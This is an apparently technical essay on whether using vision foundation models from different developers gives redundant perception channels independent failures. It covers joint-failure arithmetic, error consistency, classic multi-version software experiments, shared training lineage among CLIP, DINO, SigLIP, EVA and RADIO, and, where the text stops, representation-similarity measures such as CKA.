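# Representational Convergence between Foundation Models and the Limits of Vendor Diversity in Redundant Perception

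## Why use perception models from two developers, and when does it help?

A redundant perception system processes the same scene along two or more separate paths, so that a vehicle or robot can still act safely when one path makes an error. Some designs build each path on a foundation model, a very large neural network that a developer trains on a broad collection of data and other engineers adapt to many tasks. Vehicle and robot makers often get these models from outside developers. For redundancy, they may use models from two developers, hoping the models will fail on different scenes.

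The hope that models from two developers will make different mistakes is in doubt. The developers train on overlapping collections of web images with similar methods, and there is evidence that large models come to represent images in similar ways, which researchers call representational convergence. Whether this leads the models to make the same mistakes is a separate question. Answering it requires knowing how a shared mistake affects a redundant system and how to count such mistakes. The theory for that is about forty years old and comes from engineers who gave one specification to separate teams of programmers, hoping that the teams would make different errors.

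### Two channels and the faults they share

Suppose a delivery vehicle has two forward cameras, each feeding its own perception channel, the complete path from sensor data to a statement about the scene, such as "pedestrian ahead". Most of the channel is its backbone, a large pretrained network that turns an image into a long list of numbers called a representation, or embedding. A much smaller part, the readout or head, turns those numbers into a decision. The vehicle's maker can train the readout on its own driving images and leave the backbone as the developer supplied it.

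The vehicle brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian, so a pedestrian is in danger only when both channels miss. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) treat this arrangement as the basic case in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of two decades of work on redundant software. Some nuclear plants use the same arrangement, with two separate computers monitoring the reactor and either able to shut it down. The drawback is more false alarms, since either channel can stop the vehicle unnecessarily.

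If both channels use the same backbone and the same readout, the second one protects against little more than hardware problems such as a broken cable or a dirty lens. Copies of a component share its design faults, so an input that triggers a fault in one triggers it in all of them. In a trained network, a fault is usually a kind of image on which the learned function gives the wrong answer, rather than a faulty line of code. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) reports an example from tests of a self-driving golf cart, whose object detector was a version of the widely used network YOLO. The cart faced a panel printed with the back of a car, surrounded by a broad white margin. The network often classified the whole panel as a bed, most likely because it had learned from images with a different context. A second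 copy of the network would have made the same mistake on the same image.

Two cameras never produce exactly the same image, which helps a little even when both feed the same network. Littlewood and colleagues cite field records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The computers survived 82% of software-caused failures, because many of these depended on an exact machine state that did not recur in the other copy. They also cite an experiment in which programs got a second try on slightly altered input. The second try failed between 0 and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Similarly, mounting two cameras a few centimetres apart might recover a detection that depended on a few pixels, but it would not help if the network mistakes a car for a bed from every angle.

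In reliability engineering, a common-cause failure is the failure of several redundant channels from one shared cause. Jones (2025) states in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, that redundancy cannot reduce a system's failure probability below that of the common cause. According to Jones, about one failure in ten typically has a common cause. At that rate, a second unit can cut failures about tenfold, but a third or fourth adds almost nothing. Jones lists several remedies, including using components with different technologies and from different manufacturers. Vendor diversity applies this remedy to perception by using backbones from different developers in redundant channels so that the channels fail on different inputs.

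The aviation industry has long experience with diverse software but has never agreed on its value. Airbus used it on the A320, A330 and A340, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that keeping the teams apart would restrict the communication between software and systems engineers that catches mistakes in the requirements. Both companies, however, used different processors in their redundant computers.

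### The arithmetic of joint failure

Write pA for the probability that channel A misses the hazard in a frame, and pB for the same probability in channel B. The joint failure probability, the probability that both are wrong on the same input, is then

P(A and B fail) = pA · pB + covariance

The product of the two miss rates is how often both channels would miss the same object if their misses were unrelated. The covariance is the difference between the actual joint miss rate and that product. It is positive if the misses coincide more often than unrelated misses would, and negative if they coincide less often. Because the formula is an identity, it holds for any two channels, but it can't be used to predict the joint miss rate until someone has measured the covariance.

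The formula also doesn't require randomness inside the channels. A network with fixed weights ordinarily gives the same answer to the same image. The randomness comes from which frame appears next, so pA, pB and the covariance describe a pair of channels on a particular mix of roads, weather and hours of the day, and all three change when that mix changes.

Suppose engineers run both channels on 10,000 frames, each containing a hazard (the numbers are invented). Each channel misses the hazard in 100 frames, including 30 that both miss.

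| | B detects | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detects | 9,830 | 70 | 9,900 |
| A misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each channel misses 1% of the 10,000 frames, or 100 frames. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss the same frame at a rate of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so adding the second channel would cut the misses from 100 to 1. It actually cuts them from 100 to 30, a factor of 3.3, which makes the joint miss rate 0.003. The covariance is 0.003 − 0.0001 = 0.0029, or 29 times the joint rate expected under independence. An engineer who multiplied the two miss rates would therefore overlook 29 of the 30 joint misses.

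A factor of 3.3 is still worth having, and it is plausible. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment with professional programmers working to commercial standards. In that experiment, a second program masked about 70% of the failures that the first would have had alone, the same percentage as in the table.

### Error consistency

Joint misses are hard to compare across pairs, since two poor channels will share many misses by luck alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, dealt with this by borrowing Cohen's κ, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's answers to a questionnaire. They mark each model right or wrong on each input, ignore which wrong answer it gave, and ask how often the two marks agree. They call the result error consistency:

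κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the table, the channels agree on the 9,830 frames that both detect and the 30 that both miss, so the observed agreement is 0.986. Two independent channels with 99% accuracy would agree on 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802 of the frames. That gives κ = 0.0058 / 0.0198, or about 0.29. A κ of 0 means that the channels agree as often as they would by chance, 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs, and a negative value means that they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

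How alarming a raw agreement of 98.6% sounds, or how mild a κ of 0.29 sounds, is not a good guide to safety. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ equals the share of frames on which channel B copies channel A's result, provided the two channels are equally accurate and B is right or wrong at random, at its usual rate, on the remaining frames. The channels in the table behave as if B copied A on 29% of frames.

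For two channels with the same miss rate p, the joint failure probability is p² + κ·p·(1 − p). When p is small, the first term is negligible and the joint rate is close to κ times p. The second channel can therefore reduce the miss rate by a factor of at most about 1/κ, and improving the channels does not raise that limit if κ stays the same. For example, if both channels improve from a 1% miss rate to 0.1% while κ stays at 0.29, adding the second channel reduces misses by a factor of about 3.4, compared with 1,000 if the failures were independent.

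κ can mislead in two ways. The first arises when the models differ in accuracy. Klein and colleagues stress that κ cannot be high when one model is much more accurate than the other, however much their errors overlap. Say channel A misses 100 frames and a better channel B misses 10, all of them among A's 100. Adding A to B then catches none of B's misses, yet κ is about 0.18, lower than in the table. A safety argument therefore has to report the joint misses alongside κ.

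Small samples can also mislead. Klein and colleagues found that the 95% interval around κ can still be about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, and that the problem is worst for models close to perfect accuracy, as safety-critical channels should be. In 400 hazard frames, a channel with a 1% miss rate would miss about four, and the pair in the table would share one of those misses. If either channel happened to miss none, κ would be exactly zero whatever the other did. Small samples therefore tend to understate κ, which makes the channels look more independent than they are.

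### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, that even channels with nothing in common would not fail independently.

They start from an imaginary population of all the programmers who might write a given program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of that population whose program would fail on x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function. Now draw two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On a fixed input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), the two failures have nothing to do with each other, and both programs fail with probability θ(x)². But in use nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure probability is the average of θ² over all inputs. By the definition of variance,

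average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the independence prediction. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Models developed independently therefore fail independently only if all those inputs are equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Seeing one coin land tails makes it more likely that the condition is the one that favours tails, even though the coins do not influence each other.

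The same reasoning reproduces the table of frames almost exactly. If 1% of hazard frames are hard, and a channel misses each hard frame with probability 0.55 and each of the rest with probability 0.0045, its average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.55 + 0.99 × 0.0045, or about 1%. Two channels drawn separately both miss at a rate of 0.01 × 0.55² + 0.99 × 0.0045², or about 0.3%. In 10,000 frames that makes 30 joint misses, almost all of them on the 100 hard frames. This happens without any copying, because a miss by channel A is evidence that the frame is hard, and channel B misses more than half of the hard frames.

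If the vehicle moves to night work and hard frames rise from 1% to 5% of the total, each channel's miss rate about triples, to 3.2%, while the joint miss rate rises fivefold, to 1.5%. Adding the second channel then cuts misses by a factor of 2.1 instead of 3.3, so this kind of redundancy helps less in the harder conditions where the vehicle needs it most.

Adding channels is a slow way to compensate for correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered hypothetical programs that each fail with probability 0.0002 and take a majority vote. If the failures were independent, five programs would bring the vote's failure probability below one in a billion. When the inputs varied modestly in difficulty, it took seventeen. On an input where more than half of the population of programs fails, adding voters makes the vote worse, because the majority answer is wrong.

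The model explains dependence well but is of little use for predicting it. To estimate θ for one image, an engineer would need to run many separately developed channels on it. The results are also averages over all the pairs one might have drawn, so the pair in a given vehicle may be better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the level of dependence between versions rather than assume it.

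### Different methods, different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from a single population. That is a fair picture of two teams with the same training and tools, or of two backbones that one developer trained twice by the same recipe. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two versions come from different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the joint failure probability becomes

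average of θA · θB = (average of θA) · (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

We can see how much this matters by varying only how many of A's hard frames are also hard for B, with 1% of frames still hard for each channel.

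| Share of A's hard frames that are also hard for B | Joint misses in 10,000 frames | Gain from the second channel |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 3.3 times |
| Half | 16 | 6.4 times |
| One tenth | 3.7 | 27 times |
| None | 0.7 | 144 times |

If the channels' misses were independent, there would be one joint miss and a gain of 100. Only the last row is better than that, and an overlap of a tenth removes most of the benefit. The individual channels have the same miss rates in all four rows, so a buyer can't tell which row applies from the accuracy figures a developer publishes.

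Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming the last row for a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in one set of experimental data and a negative correlation in another, but that the negative one came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately seeded errors. They are more hopeful about the middle of the range, because two methods will seldom have identical difficulty functions. If the individual versions are equally reliable, any difference between those functions makes a pair from two methods better on average than a pair from one method. In that sense, Eckhardt and Lee's result is the pessimistic extreme.

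The condition about equal reliability matters, though, because a second backbone can miss so many hazards that its diversity doesn't make up for them. Suppose the vehicle maker finds one whose misses are unrelated to those of the first, so that κ is zero, but which misses 35% of hazards. The pair then misses 35 frames in 10,000, whereas two backbones from the better developer, with a κ of 0.29, missed 30.

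### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The argument so far is theoretical, but in 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a direct test on programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students in senior and graduate classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

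Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

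Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be about 127, based on their individual failure rates, as calculated in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. The gap is about a hundred standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

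Pairs of versions varied widely in how often they failed together, which the overall count does not show. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. Version 20 failed on every input where version 8 failed, so it could have added nothing as a backup to version 8. Independence predicts less than one joint failure for this pair. (Their κ is only about 0.51 because their failure rates are unequal.) Versions 3 and 12 failed 2,297 and 427 times but only once on the same input, as independence predicts. A buyer could not have told from two programs' failure rates whether they tended to fail on the same inputs.

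Some of the coincident failures came from programmers making the same mistake. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification called for comparing the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the programmers' mathematical knowledge, since the specification was clear on both points. They later reported, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, also caused failures on the same inputs. Similarly, two neural network backbones may miss the same pedestrian without having the same internal flaw.

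Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of multi-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment, arguing that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics' own experiments had never tested for independence. A NASA project that did test for it, with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, also rejected independence. Another objection was that Knight and Leveson had counted every joint failure, although a voting system goes wrong only if the failed versions give similar wrong answers. This objection has some merit for a program with 241 outputs, where versions can give different wrong answers, although a system without a usable majority has also failed. It doesn't apply to a hazard detector, because two channels that both miss a hazard have given the same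 wrong answer.

Diversity still helped in the experiment. The average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs, and the average group of three, taking a majority vote, failed on 0.00004, about seventeen times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on roughly one input in a million, several hundred times less often than a single program. The experiment covered only one problem, the programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The pattern has nonetheless held up since, including in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students.

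Perception has no equally famous experiment, and engineers have mostly applied the lesson by analogy. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed giving their golf cart two different neural networks as parallel object-recognition channels. They recommended diversity in training data, model architecture and development tools, but warned against assuming that the failures would be independent. They also found that retraining a network can introduce new errors, a problem that ordinary software has in a milder form. When they retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into clean sessions and attacks, its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but of the 170,603 test sessions, it now misclassified 784 that it had classified correctly before. If a backbone's developer ships an improved version, it may newly fail on images that the other channel also gets wrong, and a covariance measured before the update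 no longer describes the pair.

### What a change of developer would have to change

Some frames are hard for reasons that no developer controls. If a pedestrian in dark clothes stands in an unlit gap between two parked vans, the image may not contain enough information to detect them, and every channel that depends on that camera will tend to miss them. Other frames are hard because of how a network was trained, including what its training images showed, which images a filter removed, and what the training rewarded. The car mistaken for a bed was probably one of these. Vendor diversity can help only with this second kind, and only to the extent that developers differ in the choices that cause the difficulty.

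In Littlewood and Miller's terms, a buyer who uses backbones from two developers is betting that two developers amount to two methods. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, the closest equivalent to a vendor was the university, and the preliminary analysis found every common fault in programs from both universities. The students had different teachers, computers and compilers, but they found much the same things hard. For perception models, the question is whether changing the developer changes which images are hard.

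## How much training data, and what else, do the developers share?

Switching developers changes which images are hard only if the developers train their backbones differently. Most developers publish papers on their training choices, so an outsider can reconstruct much of a backbone's lineage, meaning the data, filters, teacher models and starting weights used to make it. Several well-known backbones were trained on data from the same web archive. In some cases, one developer used another's model to select training images, and a few backbones were trained to imitate a competitor's.

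### What the developers disclose

Many vision backbones learn from captions. The best-known is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Training uses large batches of images and captions, and adjusts CLIP's features to place each image close to its own caption and far from the others in the batch. OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from public websites that it did not name. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that OpenAI has never released the collection.

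Other backbones learn from images alone, through self-supervised learning. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's model of that name with a student network and a teacher network. The student receives one crop of an image, or an image with some patches hidden, and is trained to match the features the teacher produces from another crop or the whole image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights, so the method needs no outside model.

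The table covers eleven families of backbones. Its entries for Meta's newer models draw on *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) and *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Its entry for Google's newer models draws on *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025). Common Crawl is an organisation that archives web pages for anyone to use.

| Backbone and developer | Training images | Objective | Architecture | Other models or lists used |
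|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, OpenAI | 400 million pairs; websites undisclosed | Match images with captions | Vision transformer or convolutional network | None |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B | 2 billion pairs from Common Crawl | Match images with captions | Mostly vision transformer | OpenAI's CLIP as filter |
| CLIP models trained on DataComp | 1 billion pairs from Common Crawl | Match images with captions | Mostly vision transformer | CLIP as filter |
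| MetaCLIP, Meta | Pairs from Common Crawl | Match images with captions | Vision transformer | CLIP's list of concepts |
| DFN, Apple | Web image-text pairs | Match images with captions | Vision transformer | Filter network tuned on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr |
| SigLIP 2, Google | WebLI, 10 billion web images; websites undisclosed | Match and write captions; match views; fill in hidden patches | Vision transformer | Object detector for region labels; larger SigLIP 2 as teacher for the smallest models |
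| Perception Encoder, Meta | 2.3 billion pairs in tests of the training recipe; 22 million videos | Match images and videos with captions | Vision transformer | MetaCLIP's selection method; Llama for video captions; SAM 2 as teacher for one version |
| DINOv2, Meta | 142 million, mostly from an unnamed web crawl | Match views; fill in hidden patches | Vision transformer | Network trained on ImageNet, to select images |
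| DINOv3, Meta | Selection from 17 billion Instagram images, plus public sets | Match views; fill in hidden patches | Vision transformer; some small convolutional versions | DINOv2, to select images |
| EVA, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Public image sets | Predict CLIP's features for hidden patches | Vision transformer | CLIP as teacher |
| RADIO, NVIDIA | Web images | Reproduce the features of several teachers | Vision transformer | SAM, CLIP and DINOv2 as teachers |

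Outsiders can't count the training images that CLIP and SigLIP 2 share, because neither OpenAI nor Google has released its dataset. LAION and DataComp are public, but the evidence on how much they overlap is mostly indirect.

Oquab and colleagues measured a related kind of overlap, between a web crawl and the standard datasets on which researchers test vision models. They began with 1.3 billion crawled images and had 1.1 billion left after removing near-copies of one another. They then discarded everything that resembled an image in their evaluation datasets, about a third of the 1.1 billion, which left 744 million. They deliberately used a broad similarity threshold, so many of the discarded images were probably lookalikes rather than copies.

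### The same pages and the same list of concepts

LAION, DataComp and MetaCLIP all start from Common Crawl. Two teams that sample the same archive will pick up some of the same pictures and the same wrong captions. Even datasets with no pictures in common can have the same gaps, because the web has gaps. People seldom post a dim, blurred photograph of a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans, and when they do, the caption probably doesn't mention the pedestrian. A crawl of Instagram would therefore have much the same gap as a crawl of news sites.

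Developers also share criteria for choosing data. To build CLIP's dataset, Radford and colleagues searched for 500,000 words and phrases. They took every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added common word pairs, the titles of popular articles and the entries of WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. They kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each query. Meta later balanced MetaCLIP's data with a list derived from the same concepts, according to *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025). A hazard without a common English name is therefore likely to be scarce in both collections. Google's list is different, but Tschannen and colleagues there still took 90% of their image-text pairs from English pages.

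ImageNet, a labelled image collection from 2009, has a similar influence on models that use no captions. Oquab and colleagues built most of DINOv2's training set by taking images from existing datasets and retrieving crawled images that looked like them. They report that ImageNet and images retrieved for resembling it make up 112 million of the 142 million images, or 79%. Siméoni and colleagues started from a pool of Instagram images, but they also retrieved images resembling chosen datasets and drew one training batch in ten from ImageNet alone. Apple's filter was also tuned partly on ImageNet. Several developers' data therefore cover the common kinds of object in ImageNet well, and may share its omissions.

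### When one developer's model selects another's data

Web captions are often useless, so developers filter them. LAION, a group that publishes open image-text collections, used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption fit its image and dropped pairs that scored below 0.28. OpenCLIP, an open-source replication of CLIP, then trained on the remaining pairs. OpenCLIP's developers did not have OpenAI's data, but OpenAI's model still influenced which pairs were in their training set.

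Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, found one way this can pass on a bias. CLIP gives high scores to images that contain written words, especially if the caption repeats them, as with a book cover captioned with its title. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION images and found writing in 55% of them. For images with writing, CLIP's average score was 0.336. It fell to 0.297 when they painted over the words, but only to 0.326 when they painted over random areas of similar shape. The filter therefore favoured images containing words, although the 55% also reflects how common writing already was in images on the web.

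OpenCLIP has an even stronger bias towards written words than CLIP. To test whether the data could cause this, Lin and colleagues trained new models on selected subsets of LAION. Models trained on captions that repeat the words in the image became good at detecting text but lost most of their ability to recognise what a picture shows. On the road, two backbones with this weakness might both respond more strongly to the lettering on a van than to the vehicle itself.

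A developer can also use its own models to filter training data. Siméoni and colleagues grouped their Instagram images with DINOv2, then sampled evenly across the groups. If DINOv2 puts two kinds of scene in the same group, the sampling gives neither extra weight, so a confusion in the older model can affect the newer model's training data. A vehicle that pairs DINOv2 with DINOv3 therefore relies on two models that are linked by this filtering as well as by their developer.

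### Similar architectures and objectives

All eleven families include a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and passes information between all of them. Tschannen and colleagues kept SigLIP 2's architecture the same as its predecessor's so that users could swap in the new weights. CLIP and DINOv3 also come in convolutional versions, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. But DINOv3's convolutional versions learned from its large transformer, so they offer less variety than their architecture suggests.

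Training objectives used to differ more clearly between developers. Google and OpenAI relied on captions, while Meta's DINO models relied on images. SigLIP 2 combines the two approaches, since Tschannen and colleagues added view-matching and hidden-patch tasks that follow DINO for the last 20% of its training. This matters for diversity because, according to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), the training objective affects how consistently two models resemble each other across datasets, while architecture and size do not appear to be major factors.

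### Backbones that learned from other backbones: EVA and RADIO

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained EVA to predict, for each hidden patch of an image, the features that OpenAI's CLIP computes when it sees the whole image. If CLIP gives a cyclist in fog almost the same features as a signpost, EVA's targets for the two are also almost the same, and EVA would match them less well if it told the two apart. The later EVA-CLIP models start from weights pretrained in this way and continue training with CLIP's caption-matching objective. A buyer who pairs CLIP with EVA gets backbones from two developers in two countries, but EVA learned to reproduce CLIP's features.

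EVA imitated CLIP imperfectly, also learned from other images, and went through further training, so it need not have all of CLIP's weaknesses. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) allows a rough check. It searched for pairs of images that CLIP represented almost identically but DINOv2 represented clearly differently. It sorted the visual differences into nine types, such as orientation and number, and tested various caption-trained models on fifteen pairs of each type. A model passed a pair if it matched both images with the right descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP passed 19.3% of the pairs, and a model from the first EVA generation passed 23.0%.

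The closeness of those scores is weak evidence that EVA inherited CLIP's blind spots, because a MetaCLIP model of the same size as CLIP, trained without a CLIP teacher, passed 23.7% of the pairs. The original SigLIP and Apple's DFN did better, at 37.8% and 39.3%, but failed most of the pairs. Training with captions may be enough to produce this weakness. The search also found many images that DINOv2 separates and CLIP does not, which is a reason to expect some useful diversity between models with different objectives.

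Siméoni and colleagues describe NVIDIA's RADIO as combining three models in one backbone: CLIP, Meta's DINOv2, and Meta's SAM, which learned to outline objects from human-supervised masks. RADIO is trained by distillation, which means it learns to reproduce the features that all these teacher models produce for the same image. If DINOv2 blurs a distinction that CLIP makes, RADIO can still learn it from CLIP. That may make RADIO a better single backbone than any of its teachers, but there is less reason to expect it to be a good backup for one of them, because it is trained to match each teacher even where the teacher is wrong. If all the teachers miss the pedestrian between the vans, nothing in the features RADIO learns from indicates that someone is there.

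Two backbones can also be related without either descending from the other. One version of Meta's Perception Encoder learned partly from SAM 2, the successor to the SAM model that NVIDIA's RADIO learned from. Comparing only the product names would not reveal this connection.

In the simplest case, two products share a backbone. When *Eyes Wide Shut?* appeared, most open-source models that answer questions about images used CLIP as their vision encoder. Two of them, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do poorly on the same types of image as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. The correlations are based on only nine types of image, but the shared encoder is an obvious explanation.

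### Meeting again in the driving data

Even if a vehicle maker avoids all of this and finds two backbones with separate lineages, it still has to train a readout for each, and the easiest way is to use the same labelled driving images for both. Any mistakes in the labels then affect both channels, as do the labelling rules. If annotators were told to ignore people who are more than half hidden, both readouts learn to treat a person mostly hidden by a van as background. The shared labels act as a specification for both readouts, and that specification may be wrong. The programmers in the Knight–Leveson experiment made common errors even though the specification they shared was correct.

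A shared labelling rule can also hide the errors it causes. If the test images are labelled by the same rule, both channels ignore the half-hidden person, their outputs match the label, and the test records two correct answers. Neither the measured joint failure probability nor κ would reveal the problem. The maker chooses the driving data, so it can address this, for example by using different datasets for the two readouts and having a separate team label the test set.

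Public driving data can also enter at the pretraining stage. Cityscapes and KITTI are collections of street scenes recorded from cars. For DINOv2, Oquab and colleagues used the training images of each to retrieve a million similar images from their crawl. They also included all 1.4 million images from a street-level collection by Mapillary, a mapping service. The retrieved images and the Mapillary images together make up about 2.4% of DINOv2's training set. Siméoni and colleagues also included the Mapillary images for DINOv3. Such images probably make the backbones better on roads, but they also mean that a backbone may already have been trained on public driving data, or on similar images, before the vehicle maker starts.

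A gap shared by several backbones does not have to cause errors in the finished channels. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, tested ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, Apple and Google, and none did better than chance at using a caption to tell left from right. But a simple classifier trained on the same features was right 65 to 94% of the time on clean photographs of two objects. In cluttered scenes that classifier fell to chance, while a method using individual patch features still reached 72 to 75%. Whether a channel inherits a gap can therefore depend on its readout, so a list of shared training sources is not enough to determine whether it will.

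### Can a network tell the datasets apart?

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) offers evidence that developers' data differ, though the evidence so far suggests they are much alike. Liu and He trained a network to tell which dataset an image came from, using a million images each from YFCC, a collection from the photo site Flickr; CC, captioned images from across the internet; and DataComp. The network named the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

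If the three datasets were random samples of the same web, a network could not tell which one a new image came from more often than chance. Liu and He confirmed this by splitting YFCC into three random parts and training a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise small training sets but scored about 33% on new images, which is chance level.

Liu and He repeated their main experiment with every combination of three datasets out of six. Sixteen of the twenty combinations gave more than 80% accuracy. The other four, at 62.8 to 72.1%, were the ones that contained both DataComp and LAION. A network that always recognised the third dataset but could only guess between DataComp and LAION would score 66.7%, so these two are hard to tell apart. Liu and He put this down to both datasets coming from Common Crawl and being filtered with CLIP. Separately built datasets can evidently be very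 different, but not if they start from the same archive and apply the same filter.

It is less clear which features the network used in the other cases. Liu and He blurred the images, changed their colours and added noise, but accuracy stayed at 75% or more. They took this as evidence that the network was not relying on superficial traces. To isolate what each kind of information contributes, *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) followed up by training classifiers on altered versions of the images, such as depth maps, which keep a scene's layout but discard its texture.

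Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a superficial trace that those tests had not removed. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a standard size leaves faint marks. The researchers gave the trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures, originally 100 pixels square, a common size in DataComp. Each network classified 746 to 831 of them as DataComp. When they shrank all the real images to half the usual size and enlarged them again, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

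Saleknia and Sabokrou then used DINOv2 to group images by content, without dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of images, and they conclude that the datasets differ little in content, which seems too strong. The grouping method finds the most obvious divisions among the images, such as people and products, and these need not follow the boundaries between datasets even if one has many more products than another. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features with dataset labels reached 67% accuracy. Some of that may come from traces of resizing, but the people in Liu and He's study also did somewhat better than chance, and they mentioned scenery in YFCC and products on white backgrounds in DataComp. The datasets probably do differ in content, but by less than the 84.7% accuracy suggests.

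In an experiment more directly relevant to vendor diversity, Liu and He trained the same kind of self-supervised network on each dataset and measured its loss, or error on the training task, on new images from all six. Every network did best on its own dataset. On LAION images, the network trained on LAION had a loss of 1.78, the one trained on DataComp had 1.80, and the one trained on Flickr images had 2.76. The source of the training data thus affected which collections were hard for a network, but switching between LAION and DataComp, both filtered samples of Common Crawl, made little difference. These losses are averages over whole collections, so two networks with very different losses could still fail on the same image of a dark street.

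## How is the similarity of two models' representations measured?

Anyone who can run two backbones can check directly how similar they are by giving them the same images and comparing the features they produce. A developer's papers can reveal that the backbones learned from similar data, but not how similar the finished backbones are. Researchers use several measures for the comparison, and these can give completely different results for the same two models. Some also give high scores to unrelated models.

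### Comparing relations instead of features

Two models' features cannot simply be compared by position, first with first and second with second. One backbone may produce 768 features per image and another 1,024. Even when these widths match, training does not fix the order of the features, so two copies of a network that start from different random weights can learn the same distinctions and store them in a different order.

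Two networks can also distribute the same information differently across their features. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out that if you multiply a layer's features by an invertible matrix, and the next layer's weights by the inverse, the network's output stays the same. One network may therefore record how dark a scene is in a single feature, while another spreads that information over fifty. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, mention individual "Rosetta neurons" that do respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But an earlier study cited by Kornblith and colleagues tried to match groups of neurons and found only very small matching groups in the intermediate layers.

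Researchers can compare two models by comparing the relations among images in each model's representations. For each model separately, they compute how similar every image is to every other image. The results form a table with one row and one column per image, so the two models' tables are the same size even if their representations have different widths. Rotating all of a model's features together doesn't change its table, because rotation preserves distances and angles.

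### Linear CKA and mKNN on four images

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how well two such tables agree. Write X for model A's features, with one row per image and one column per feature, and Y for model B's features on the same images in the same order. First, centre the features by subtracting each column's average from that column. Then form the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, whose entries are the inner products of pairs of images: multiply the two images' values feature by feature and add up the results. An inner product is positive if two images differ from the average image in similar ways, and negative if they differ in opposite ways. Linear CKA is

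CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

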